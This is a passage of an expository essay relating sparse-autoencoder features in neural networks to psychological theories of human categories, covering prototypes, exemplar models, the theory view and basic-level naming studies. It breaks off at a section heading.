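# What makes a learned feature interpretable to people: evidence from research on human categories

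## Learned features, categories and what counts as understanding

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Its designers write the training procedure, which sets the weights on the connections between neurons, but nobody decides what any particular neuron will detect. Interpretability research tries to find this out after training, often by studying features. A feature is a number computed inside the network that is high for some inputs and low for others, and its activation is its value on a given input. For example, a feature's activation might rise whenever a text is about baseball.

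A feature is of little use to an interpreter who cannot understand what it responds to, so studying interpretability means studying people as well as networks. For about fifty years, psychologists have studied which groupings people find natural, learn easily and extend correctly to new cases. A feature also groups the inputs it responds to, so these findings may help explain why people can understand some features and not others.

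*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of "feature": single neurons, directions in a network's activation space (fixed mixtures of many neurons), the units that a sparse autoencoder learns, and the nodes of a circuit. The sparse-autoencoder sense is now dominant. Some definitions also require a feature to match something people recognise. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "feature" for representations that correspond to a human-interpretable concept, although they grant that networks may also hold reusable units of information for which people have no words. Such a definition assumes that features are interpretable, whereas a purely numerical definition leaves that question open for research. Psychologists often use "feature" for a property of an object, such as having wings, but "attribute" is a safer word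 for that meaning.

### From mixed neurons to sparse autoencoders

The obvious place to look for features is in single neurons. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a very small language model with a layer of 512 neurons, one of which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A well-known image classifier has a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

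The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network may have to represent far more things than it has neurons, and because only a few of them appear in any one input, it can represent each with its own mixture of neurons, at the risk of occasional interference. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Their example has four equally common kinds of context, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next word, and a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's word with certainty but must divide its prediction among three words in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always has two words to choose between,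 and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training to reduce the loss favours the mixed neuron.

Whether a neuron counts as mixed also depends on the observer. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites Cammarata's argument that seemingly polysemantic neurons often detect a single coherent pattern. The paper itself treats polysemanticity as relative to human vocabulary. An observer with one word for both cat faces and car fronts would not consider the classifier's neuron mixed.

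A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large stock. Write x for the activations of one layer on one piece of input, which in Bricken and colleagues' model is a list of 512 numbers. The SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a fixed direction in activation space, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i. In the plain version of the method, fᵢ(x) is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations. The penalty drives most activations to zero, so each input is represented as a mixture of a few features. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion data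 points, and the one they examined most closely had 4,096 features for the 512 neurons.

They found these features far easier to read than the neurons. One member of the team scored a sample of both without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the scorer could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team regarded anything above about 8 as quite interpretable. This was one expert's judgment of the team's own method, so it is weak evidence of how well a newcomer would do. Researchers also still study neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can serve as a basis as sparse as SAE features.

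SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features. It doesn't measure whether people can understand those features, so someone has to check that separately.

### How an interpreter works

An interpreter normally runs the network over a large dataset, records the feature's activation on every input, and examines the inputs with the strongest activations, perhaps twenty of them. The interpreter looks for what these examples have in common and writes a feature description, a short text such as "legal disclaimers". Because an SAE can have millions of features, researchers often have a language model write the descriptions from the same kind of examples.

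Bricken and colleagues distrust relying on top examples because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in them, and their other meanings appear only at weaker activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a description as a hypothesis and grades the support for it. Support is weak if the label rests on selected activating examples, and moderate if it predicts activation on unseen inputs, both positive and negative. The strongest support comes from hard negatives, which resemble the real cases but should not activate the feature, and from tests that distinguish the feature from similar ones.

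### Treating a feature as a category

A category is a set of things that people treat as equivalent for some purpose. A feature also marks out a set, the inputs on which its activation is above zero. Zhang and colleagues build on this parallel, arguing that interpreters work from examples and so interpret a set of examples rather than a direction in space. Interpreting a feature then means finding a human category with the same members as that set, and the match can fail in two ways. In their illustration, three features all cover tigers and one of them also covers cars. The word "tiger" therefore doesn't single out one feature, and the feature for tigers and cars has no ordinary name.

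Even if a learned feature and a human category have exactly the same members, they may differ in meaning. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, draws on the philosophers' distinction between a concept's extension (the things that fall under it) and its meaning. A network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees a plane. The two readings could agree on every picture in a dataset of airport photographs, but they would disagree on a picture of a chrome towel rail.

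People judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin. A feature's activations also range from strong to weak, but a weak activation does not always indicate a marginal example of a category. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows strong and weak activations for two features from a text classifier. One feature responds most strongly to nuclear weapons and more weakly to international conflict in general, which could be read as membership fading towards the edge of a category. The other responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle. Its weaker activations include "shuttle" in a context unrelated to space and "enterprise" where the word refers to the aircraft carrier, which shares its name with a shuttle but is not a marginal example of one.

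The input that activates a feature most strongly may be an extreme case rather than an ordinary one. In a plain SAE, the activation is proportional to how far the network's internal state lies beyond a flat boundary, so it can keep rising well past its value for an average member of the category.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the features active on each human category's name with those active on the names of its members, and ranked the members by the overlap. The rankings were essentially uncorrelated with people's judgments of how typical each member is. They compared whole sets of features and counted each feature as on or off, so they did not test how a single feature's activation varies. The idea that a feature works like a human category, with activation as graded membership, is an assumption that needs to be tested.

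### Five things that "understanding a feature" can mean

People who say they understand a feature may have quite different abilities in mind. A simple feature found by Bricken and colleagues, which responds to text in Arabic script, can illustrate five of them. Language models read text in units called tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

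The most basic ability is to tell whether the feature will respond to a new passage. The person can say, for example, that it will respond to a page of Arabic, Farsi or Urdu, but only faintly or not at all to a page of Russian.

People can sort passages by a feature without being able to name it correctly. For example, "Arabic script" is a better name than "Arabic" for a feature that also responds to Urdu. But someone who thought of the feature as "Arabic", or had no name for it, could still sort passages almost perfectly if nearly all of them came from Arabic newspapers.

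Pointing to where the feature responds within a passage is harder. The software that cuts text into tokens often splits one Arabic character into two tokens, and the feature typically comes on only at the last of them. In a random sample, it also stayed off at five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", where another feature came on instead. A person who knows that the feature concerns Arabic script would still get these places wrong. For images, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, test the two abilities separately by asking some people to click where a feature responds in a new picture and others to describe the feature in words. They note that a feature can respond in a predictable place but be hard to describe, or be easy to name but hard to point to.

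To judge borderline cases, an interpreter needs to know what activates a feature weakly. For the feature named "Arabic script", 98% of tokens with an activation above 5 are in Arabic script, but only 25% are when the feature is barely active. The name doesn't explain the other 75%, and an interpreter who had seen only the top examples would not know that those tokens activate the feature at all.

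Lastly, a person may know what the feature does to the model's output. When Bricken and colleagues switched the feature off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. When they held it at its highest observed value while the model continued a string of counting numbers, the model produced text that fitted their interpretation. Here the feature's effect on the output matches what activates it, but knowing one does not guarantee knowing the other, so Lamsiyah and colleagues separate descriptions of what activates a feature from descriptions of what it contributes to the output. Sometimes a feature's effect on the output explains why it responds to an unexpected input. In the same small model, a feature for DNA sequences also responds to part of the prefix "5'-", which is not itself DNA. This makes sense because DNA comes next and the feature helps to predict it.

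Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, holds that a part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active on instances of the concept and if removing or altering it changes the role the concept plays in the prediction.

### A true description and a person's grasp

A person can read an accurate description of a feature and still understand very little. "Responds to the last token of a character in Arabic script" is accurate, but useless to someone who has never heard of tokens. A reader of Urdu who had looked through fifty examples might be good at predicting when the feature activates but describe it badly. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes explanation for theorists from explanation for ordinary people, such as a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis. A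 description that helps the theorist may not help the patient. Understanding also comes in degrees. Freiesleben gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones. Similarly, someone may recognize a feature's typical cases but be unsure about borderline ones.

Testing a description of a feature is different from testing a person's grasp of it. Testing a description requires only the text, the feature and some new inputs, with no person taking part. This test is worth running because *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports numerous features whose automated labels do not fit their behaviour. Testing a grasp requires asking a person a question whose answer they have not seen. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) includes a small study that did this, with 21 initial participants and two image features, one for leafless branches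 and one for bodies of water. The participants first said what each feature responds to, and then predicted its score on each of sixteen patches in new images. A participant who wrote "water" but predicted the scores wrongly would have a true description of the feature and a poor grasp of it.

The evidence comes from fields that have had little contact. Psychologists have explained categories by summaries of typical attributes (prototypes), by remembered members (exemplars) and by background knowledge (the theory view), and they have measured how people name, rate and learn categories. Their experiments can show which kinds of category people find easy, and so suggest which features should be readable, but they used birds, furniture and invented figures rather than network features. Experiments in which people predict, locate or describe a feature's responses test directly whether features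 are readable, but only for the features and people in the sample. Machine judges, which are models that score descriptions in place of people, can cover a whole SAE, but their scores are evidence about human understanding only to the extent that they agree with human performance.

Other researchers compare models' categories with people's, and study how a larger SAE splits a broad feature into narrow ones or lets a specific feature absorb some of a general one's cases. These comparisons show where the groupings differ, but not that people could never learn the model's groupings. Studies of people who use explanations also compare how well people believe they understand with how well they do on a test, which most other studies don't do.

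## Theories of how people represent categories

A person who has learned what a feature responds to has learned a category, and something in their memory must let them sort new inputs. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed that this is a definition, a summary of typical attributes, a store of remembered cases, or a body of explanatory knowledge. The four proposals matter to interpretability because they have different implications for which sets of inputs people can learn to sort, and for whether someone who sorts well should also be able to say how.

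### Definitions

For most of the subject's history, philosophers took a concept (the mental representation of a category) to be a definition. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) explains that, on this view, a concept encodes conditions that are each necessary for membership and together sufficient for it. A bachelor is an unmarried adult man, so a person decides whether Smith is a bachelor by checking those three conditions, and Smith is not a bachelor if he fails any of them. Margolis and Laurence write elsewhere that learning reverses this process, with the learner starting from the conditions and assembling them into a concept.

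The view was attractive because it used one structure to explain how people learn a category, how they sort things into it, what its name refers to, and why they can know without a survey that all bachelors are men. Laboratory research began from a similar assumption. Medin and Rips (2005) write in *Concepts and Categories* that mid-century psychologists taught people artificial categories, such as figures that are both red and striped, and studied how they discovered the rule. These psychologists mostly ignored everyday categories or assumed that they have the same kind of rule.

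But almost nobody could find rules that define a category. Ludwig Wittgenstein considered "game", but patience involves no competition, and throwing a ball against a wall and catching it involves no winning or losing. Jerry Fodor's attempt to define the verb "to paint", which Laurence and Margolis retell, met a new counterexample with each revision. Covering a surface with paint is not enough, since a paint factory that explodes over some spectators has not painted them. Requiring an agent still lets in someone who kicks over a bucket and covers their own shoes. Requiring an intention lets in Michelangelo, who deliberately covered the Sistine Chapel ceiling with paint but was painting a picture on it, not painting the ceiling. The next version, which specifies the painter's primary intention, has problems as well. Someone who keeps adding exceptions to a description of a learned feature is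 in a similar position.

Psychologists also objected to the idea that every member of a category meets the same conditions, because people treat some members as better examples than others and are quicker to confirm that the better ones belong. If all members met the same conditions, they should all be equally good examples, as Medin and Schaffer point out in *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978).

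A learned feature has an exact definition, since an activation above zero is necessary and sufficient for an input to belong to its set. This definition doesn't help someone reading a passage of text, who cannot see the activations. Older versions of the definitional view required conditions that people could ultimately check with their senses. An interpreter similarly needs a condition that a person can check by looking at the input. The failure to define "game" does not show that such conditions never exist. "Contains Arabic script" is close to such a condition for the Arabic-script feature's strong activations, but not for its weak ones.

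### Prototypes

Prototype theories, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s, put a summary in place of the definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, illustrates the process with trees. A person sees many of them and gradually forms a record of what trees tend to be like: they have bark and green leaves, they grow fairly tall, and birds nest in them. Attributes that turn up more often get more weight. The person then judges a new object by how much of the weighted record it matches, which in the simplest version is a sum:

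similarity to the prototype = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Here mₖ is 1 if the object has attribute k and 0 if it does not, and wₖ is the weight of that attribute. Suppose someone has studied passages that activate a baseball feature and formed a summary with a weight of 3 for a team name, 2 for a score and 1 for a mention of the crowd. A passage with a team name and a score gets a total of 5, and one with only a score gets 2. No single attribute is necessary, and some members are better examples than others, which the definitional view could not explain.

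For an attribute that varies in amount, such as size, the summary of a category is roughly the average of its members. For colour, it is more likely to be the most common value, because Medin and Schaffer note that people who have seen red and blue items do not act as though they had seen purple ones.

Two experimental results seemed to show that people form such summaries. Participants who had learned to sort distorted versions of a pattern could sort the undistorted pattern, which they had never seen, about as quickly and accurately as the versions they had practised on. After several days, they had also forgotten more about the practised versions than about the undistorted pattern. This suggested that a summary survives in memory while the individual cases fade.

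Because a prototype model adds up each attribute's contribution separately, it cannot represent attributes that matter only in combination. A plain SAE feature is also a weighted sum, but it adds up activations inside the network, whereas a person adds up attributes they can see. A feature can therefore be a simple sum of activations and still cover a set that no weighted list of visible attributes picks out, as with the classifier's neuron for cat faces and car fronts.

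A summary that gives only a category's average also leaves out how much its members vary. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) gives the example of a sphere whose size is halfway between a basketball's and a watermelon's. It is more likely to be a watermelon, because watermelons come in many sizes and basketballs do not, but someone who knew only the two average sizes would have no reason to prefer either answer.

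### Remembered cases

Medin and Schaffer proposed that people can sort without using a summary at all. In their context model, a new item acts as a cue that brings similar stored items to mind, along with the category each belonged to. These stored items are exemplars. The chance that a person answers "A" is

P(A) = summed similarity to the stored members of A ÷ summed similarity to all stored items

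The model calculates how similar two items are by giving each attribute a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the items match on it, and multiplying the numbers. One number near zero therefore brings the whole product close to zero, even if the items match on many other attributes. This would explain why people do not classify a mannequin as a human being, although the two are alike in many ways. If the numbers were added instead, the many matches could outweigh the single mismatch.

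Multiplying also gives one close match and one distant match a higher summed similarity than two moderate matches. If s is the similarity of two items that differ in one attribute, an item that differs from one stored case in one attribute and from another in three has a summed similarity of s + s³. An item that differs from both stored cases in two attributes has a summed similarity of 2s². The first total is larger by s(1 − s)², which is positive whenever s is between 0 and 1.

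Medin and Schaffer tested this difference in experiments. In one, 32 volunteers learned to sort nine cards into two categories, A and B. The cards showed geometric figures that varied in colour, form, size and number. If 1 stands for the value of each attribute that is more common in category A, and 0 for the other value, the five A cards were 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and the four B cards were 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. Card 1110 has three of A's four typical values and 1010 has only two, so a model that adds up attributes cannot predict that 1110 is harder to sort. But 1110 is one change away from two B cards and only one A card, while 1010 is one change away from two A cards and no B card. If s is 0.3 for every attribute, the context model gives a 71% chance of sorting 1110 correctly and an 85% chance for 1010. The volunteers did find 1110 harder, making an average of 4.9 errors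 on it during learning, compared with 3.3 on 1010.

The model can also explain the two results that seemed to require a summary. A pattern at the centre of a category usually resembles many stored members and few non-members, so people should sort it well even if they have never seen it. In this model, forgetting makes stored items harder to tell apart, which harms performance most on the practised items because their advantage came from matching their own record exactly.

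Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model extends the idea to attributes that vary continuously. It replaces the table of matches and mismatches with a distance, and makes similarity fall off exponentially:

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

The constant c is the person's sensitivity. When it is high, only close neighbours affect the judgement. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* shows how this model relates to the earlier one. If the distance is the sum of the differences on each attribute, the exponential of that sum is a product with one term per attribute, as in Medin and Schaffer's model.

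### A feature with two clusters

The difference between averaging and remembering matters most for polysemantic features. Suppose inputs lie on a line, where distance measures how different they seem to a person. A feature responds to inputs at 0 and 10 but not at 5. Someone has studied one input at each of these three points and knows which ones activate the feature.

The members average 5, where the feature doesn't respond, so a model that measures similarity to this average ranks the non-member as the best example of the category. Also comparing inputs with a prototype of the non-members doesn't help, because that prototype is at 5 too. Every input is equally close to both prototypes, so the person can only guess.

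In the exemplar model with c = 1, an input at 0 has a summed similarity to the members of e⁰ + e⁻¹⁰, or about 1.00005, and a similarity to the non-member of e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. The chance of answering "responds" is therefore 1.00005 ÷ 1.00678, or about 0.99. For an input at 5, the summed similarity to the members is 2e⁻⁵, or about 0.0135, and the similarity to the non-member is 1, so the chance is 0.0135 ÷ 1.0135, or about 0.01. The same calculation gives the other values below.

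| Input at | Does the feature respond? | Similarity to the members' average (c = 1) | Exemplar model's chance of "responds" (c = 1) | Exemplar model's chance of "responds" (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 5 | No | 1 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 10 | Yes | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The last column shows that remembering cases does not guarantee correct answers. A person with c = 0.1 barely distinguishes the three inputs and gives the wrong answer at 5 more than half the time, because two distant members together outweigh one exact match. This might happen to a newcomer looking at medical scans, or at text in a script they can't read.

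A second limit is that if a person has stored only members, the formula gives a probability of 1 of answering "responds" to any input, because the numerator and denominator are equal. Real people know other categories and would not say yes to everything, but they would not have learned where this feature stops responding. An interpreter who looks only at the strongest-activating examples is in nearly the same position. If those examples all come from the cluster at 0, the interpreter also cannot learn from them that there is a cluster at 10.

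A prototype theorist can account for the two-cluster case by allowing a separate summary for each cluster. Zubek and Kuncheva argue that, technically, prototype and exemplar theories differ only in how many reference points represent a category, from one to every known member, with many possible models in between. That is a fair mathematical point, but a learner has to notice that there are two clusters before summarising them, and can store individual cases without noticing this.

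### Sorting without a description

In the exemplar model, a person sorts a new input by recalling a similar case and its category, without working out what the category's members have in common. Someone could therefore sort inputs almost perfectly and have no rule to report, because they didn't use one. If pressed, they would have to make up a description from whatever cases they could recall. That description might be wrong, or cover only one cluster, without affecting how they sort. Medin and Schaffer claim only that sorting doesn't depend on knowledge about whole categories, not that people lack such knowledge.

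Looking for a rule can also change what a person remembers. Medin and Schaffer describe someone who suspects that red cards belong in one pile and green cards in the other. That person may remember little about the shapes, so two cards that differ only in shape will later seem nearly identical. By the same reasoning, an interpreter who decides early that an image feature represents "water" may not remember the details that would have shown this description to be too broad.

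Much of the evidence that people sort by remembered cases comes from artificial categories that suit the theory. The nine-card design has been used in more than 30 experiments. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda, as reported by Zubek and Kuncheva, objected that it has very few examples, an ambiguous structure and only two values for each attribute, and so looks nothing like a natural category. It is also very hard to learn. In one experiment, only 36 of 96 participants managed a single error-free run through the nine cards in 32 attempts. Perhaps people resort to memorising when a category offers nothing better. Critics also doubted that a store of cases could generalise well, although kernel methods, a successful family of machine-learning techniques, work in much the same way.

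Prototype and exemplar models did about equally well in a study of how people categorize photographs. The study, reviewed in *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2021), collected more than 500,000 human judgments of images from ten categories. The researchers used several methods, including the activations of image-recognition networks, to place each image in a space of many dimensions, then fitted both kinds of model to the judgments. The choice of space affected the fit much more than the choice of model, and network activations gave the best fit. In simulations, exemplar models had an advantage in spaces of few dimensions, but not in spaces of many dimensions with a great deal of training data.

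The two theories performed equally well in the study, but that need not hold for learned features. The study's ten categories were ordinary ones that already have names, and nobody chose them for falling into separate clusters. Learned features can be as disjointed as the one on the line, and the two theories make clearly different predictions about such features. The space still matters, because whether inputs form one cluster or two depends on which ones seem alike to the person. For example, a biologist may see one group where a layperson sees two.

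### Explanatory knowledge

Both kinds of theory rely on similarity. In 1985 Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, who had devised the context model, argued that similarity is too unconstrained to explain why a category makes sense. How similar two things are depends on which attributes count and how heavily. A cat's face and the front of a car are alike in having a symmetrical outline with two round shiny parts, but very different if being alive is the attribute that counts. A model with adjustable weights can fit either judgment, but the explanation then depends on the weights, and the model does not explain where they come from. *Respects for Similarity*, a later article that Medin co-wrote, examines whether similarity has any substance of its own given this criticism.

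Murphy and Medin argued that people's knowledge of the world holds a category together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts sports cars with the set of things that are either electrons or clown wigs. A list of attributes can describe either set, but the attributes of a sports car explain one another. The engine makes the car loud, the engine and shape make it fast, and the speed and looks make it expensive. Nothing similar connects electrons with clown wigs. Psychologists call a category coherent when its members and attributes are connected in this way. The theory view, or theory-theory, is the position that this coherence comes from background knowledge and causal beliefs.

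Much everyday knowledge does not meet the demanding requirements for a theory that the encyclopedia takes from the developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff. A theory must be abstract, coherent and usually causal, it must predict and explain things beyond the evidence that gave rise to it, and it must change when counterevidence builds up. People's causal understanding is also often shallower than they believe. Supporters of the view that concepts depend on theories disagree about whether a concept is part of a theory or is itself a small theory. Either way, what a person already knows affects what they can see in a set of examples.

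Bricken and colleagues' DNA feature, which also responds to part of the prefix "5'-", illustrates how this would work. To someone who judges by appearance, the response to the prefix looks like a mistake or a second meaning. Someone who knows that biologists write the prefix in front of a sequence can see why a feature that helps to predict DNA would respond there, and might even have expected it. Both people have seen the same examples, so they differ in their knowledge of how DNA is written rather than in their memory.

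Critics of the theory view object that the analogy with theories conflates several problems: what makes a concept useful and informative, what makes it refer to the things it does, what makes a set of objects a single category, and why concepts combine as they do. They argue that each problem either has no general solution or is one the analogy does little to solve. These distinctions also matter for features. A feature that responds to the second half of a split character is highly informative about the text, and a description can pick out its members exactly, although no causal story makes them feel like a natural group. Calling such a feature "incoherent" would obscure that people could learn to predict when it responds.

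People also find explanations too easily. Someone who sees a feature respond to cat faces and car fronts can decide that it detects "things that seem to look at you", and the set will then make sense to them. The explanation may be right, since some apparently mixed neurons do turn out to detect one pattern. But the feeling that the set makes sense is no evidence for it. Someone has to test the explanation by checking whether the feature also responds to other things that fit it, such as owls or electrical sockets.

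### More than one kind of representation

After decades of argument, each theory had results in its favour and others it could not explain. Machery (2010), in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, concludes that the theories are not really rivals. He defines a concept as the knowledge about something that people retrieve by default when they sort things, reason or understand speech, and he holds that one person may have several concepts of the same category, such as a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory.

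He gives two tests for whether pieces of knowledge belong to different concepts. Suppose someone knows that water is usually transparent and that it consists of H₂O molecules. These belong to different concepts if recalling one does not make it easier to recall and use the other. They also belong to different concepts if they lead to opposite judgments about the same liquid and the person lets neither judgment overrule the other. Conflict alone isn't enough, because one judgment may overrule the other. Someone who pictures grandmothers as grey-haired may still accept that a young-looking woman with grandchildren is a grandmother, in which case the grey hair is a rule of thumb within a single concept.

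The tests apply equally well to a person who has read a feature description and also looked through fifty examples. The person might combine the description with the remembered examples, or might use them separately, repeating the description when asked what the feature does and relying on the examples when asked to predict its behavior. A researcher could find out by choosing inputs for which the description and the examples lead to different predictions.

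Machery also argues that psychologists should give up the word "concept" because it covers things with too little in common. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his evidence falls far short of supporting such a drastic conclusion. Weiskopf (2010), in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, accepts the variety but takes it to support pluralism, the view that there are several kinds of concept, rather than the elimination of concepts. *Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids* combines pluralism with the idea of a hybrid, a single concept made up of several kinds of information. Some philosophers would also include definitions, as the kind of concept people use when they reason slowly and deliberately. Most of these writers agree that people may draw on different knowledge in different tasks, which matters much more for interpretability than whether psychologists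 keep the word "concept".

Nosofsky and Johansen showed that a single exemplar model, which compares new cases with remembered ones, can reproduce many of the results that had led others to propose multiple systems. In their account, people who seem to follow a rule are comparing cases while attending to one attribute, and people who seem to use a prototype are comparing cases with low sensitivity to their differences. This explanation needs only one system, but it relies on letting similarity change with attention, which leaves open Murphy and Medin's question of what directs attention. Background knowledge is an obvious candidate. People might well sort by remembered cases and still use what they know to decide which cases count as similar.

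### Predictions about learned features

If people represent categories by definitions, they should understand a feature when a short rule describes what it responds to and they can check whether an input fits the rule. Once they have read the rule, seeing examples should add little. Without such a rule, they should not understand the feature, however many examples they see.

Prototype theories predict that people will be good at judging which inputs a feature responds to when those inputs form one cluster, even for central inputs they have never seen. When the inputs form two clusters, people should do badly and wrongly expect the feature to respond to inputs between them. People should also learn more from typical examples than from extreme ones, since the average of extreme examples can be far from the cluster's center.

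On the exemplar view, people can predict a polysemantic feature if they have seen cases from each of its clusters and can tell them apart from nearby non-members. Adding those non-members to the examples should improve people's predictions even if it doesn't improve their descriptions. Some people should predict a feature well but describe it badly. They should be unable to predict cases from a cluster they have never seen, however well they know the others.

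The theory view's distinctive prediction is that how well people interpret a feature depends on what they already know. Given the same examples, a biologist should predict better than a layperson which new inputs the DNA feature responds to, but the two should do equally well when a feature responds to something they understand equally well. Knowledge should also cause errors when a feature responds to fewer things than an explanation would lead people to expect. For example, if a feature responds to rivers and lakes but not to a glass of water, people who think of it as a water feature should wrongly predict that it responds to the glass.

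Pluralism, the claim that people use several kinds of representation, is harder to test because almost any result fits it. It becomes testable once a researcher states in advance which kind people use for each task. For example, people might rely on remembered cases to predict a feature's response and on a summary or a rule to describe the feature. If so, changing the training examples could improve one ability without changing the other, and a high score for descriptions would be poor evidence that people can predict the feature's response.

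## The level of detail people prefer in naming and attribute-listing studies

Any object belongs to many categories. A kitchen chair is also a chair, a piece of furniture and a physical object. Theories of how people represent a category leave open which of these categories people will use. In practice, people strongly prefer one level of detail, which psychologists call the basic level. For most people, "chair" is at this level. "Furniture" is a more general, or superordinate, category, and "kitchen chair" is a more specific, or subordinate, category.

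Learned features also vary in how general they are. One might respond to any text about sport, another only to baseball, and another only to baseball scores. A person interpreting a feature has to identify how general it is as well as its subject, and may lean towards the basic level even when the feature is broader or narrower.

### How many attributes people list at each level

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argued that people prefer one level because attributes come in clusters. Feathered creatures, for example, are more likely than furry ones to have wings. The researchers chose nine everyday taxonomies (hierarchies of categories), each with one name at the top, three in the middle and six at the bottom, for 90 names in all. Each of 200 psychology students saw names from only one level. For each name, 20 students spent 90 seconds listing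 all the attributes they could think of, and the researchers counted only attributes that at least six of them listed. The table gives the counts for five of the taxonomies, averaged over the names at the lower two levels.

| Taxonomy | Top level | Middle level | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 3 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Clothing | 3 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Vehicles | 4 | 8.7 | 11.2 |
| Fish | 6 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
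| Birds | 11 | 14.7 | 15.3 |

People listed six more shared attributes for names such as "chair" than for "furniture", but only another 1.3 for narrower names such as "kitchen chair". Seven judges then checked the lists, and the researchers changed an entry only when all seven agreed. After these corrections, "furniture" had no shared attributes, names such as "chair" averaged 7.0, and names such as "kitchen chair" averaged 7.8. Two more people described 20 real or pictured examples of each of nine basic categories and listed almost the same attributes, so the pattern does not come only from how people remember names.

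Among the biological categories, the results for "bird", "fish" and "tree" resembled those for "chair" rather than "furniture". The students already listed 11 attributes for "bird", and more specific names added few. The researchers had expected "sparrow", "trout" and "oak" to be basic instead, because the anthropologist Brent Berlin had found that the first plant names to develop in a language are at the level of oak and maple.

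Rosch and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that their city-dwelling students did not know what distinguishes an oak from a maple. They also considered that there might be no clear difference, since oaks and maples overlap in tree shape, leaf shape and seed type in a guide to all the North American species. Berlin replied that villagers see only a few local varieties of each, and these may be quite distinct. On his account, the basic level depends on both what a person knows and which examples they have seen.

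### Shapes, names and speed

Attribute lists depend on words, so the researchers also compared shapes. They traced outlines from 64 pictures, four for each of 16 basic categories, and adjusted them to the same size and orientation. In 15 of 16 comparisons, an outline overlapped more with others from its own basic category than with those from other basic categories in the same superordinate category. For instance, a car's outline would overlap more with those of other cars than with a motorcycle's.

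The researchers then averaged pairs of outlines. When both outlines came from the same basic category, students named that category correctly 78% of the time. When they came from different basic categories, such as a chair and a bed, students recognized the result as furniture no better than chance unless they could still make out one of the original objects.

People also used basic names almost every time they named pictured objects. In one experiment, 1,595 of students' 1,618 written answers were at the basic level. Even students whose packets contained two kinds of each object wrote basic names, although only subordinate names would have told all the pictures apart. They usually knew the other names, since a separate group of students made no errors in recognizing superordinate names and very few with the subordinate names of non-biological objects. However, the instructions did not ask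 anyone to tell the pictures apart, so the experiment shows what people say by default rather than how precise they can be.

Forty-five students heard a name, saw a picture half a second later, and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. For matching pairs, they took an average of 535 milliseconds with basic names, 591 with superordinate names and 659 with subordinate names.

Hearing a name can also help someone find an object, but only if the name is specific enough. Eighty students had a fifth of a second to decide which side of a partly obscured card contained a picture of an object. With no clue, they were right 81% of the time. This rose to 90% if they first heard the basic name and 88% if they heard the subordinate name. With the superordinate name, they were right 69% of the time, which did not differ significantly from the score with no clue. Rosch and colleagues argue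 that this is because nobody can picture furniture in general. Someone who has read that an image feature responds to "furniture" may similarly have little idea what to look for.

Young children could use basic categories before they could name them. Three-year-olds saw three pictures, two of them from the same basic category, and had to pick the two that were alike. They chose the right pair 99% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%, but named only 65% of the pairs correctly. When the matching pictures shared only a superordinate category, such as "animal", they chose correctly 55% of the time. A test that relied on their descriptions would have greatly underestimated their ability to sort.

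### Measuring how useful a category is

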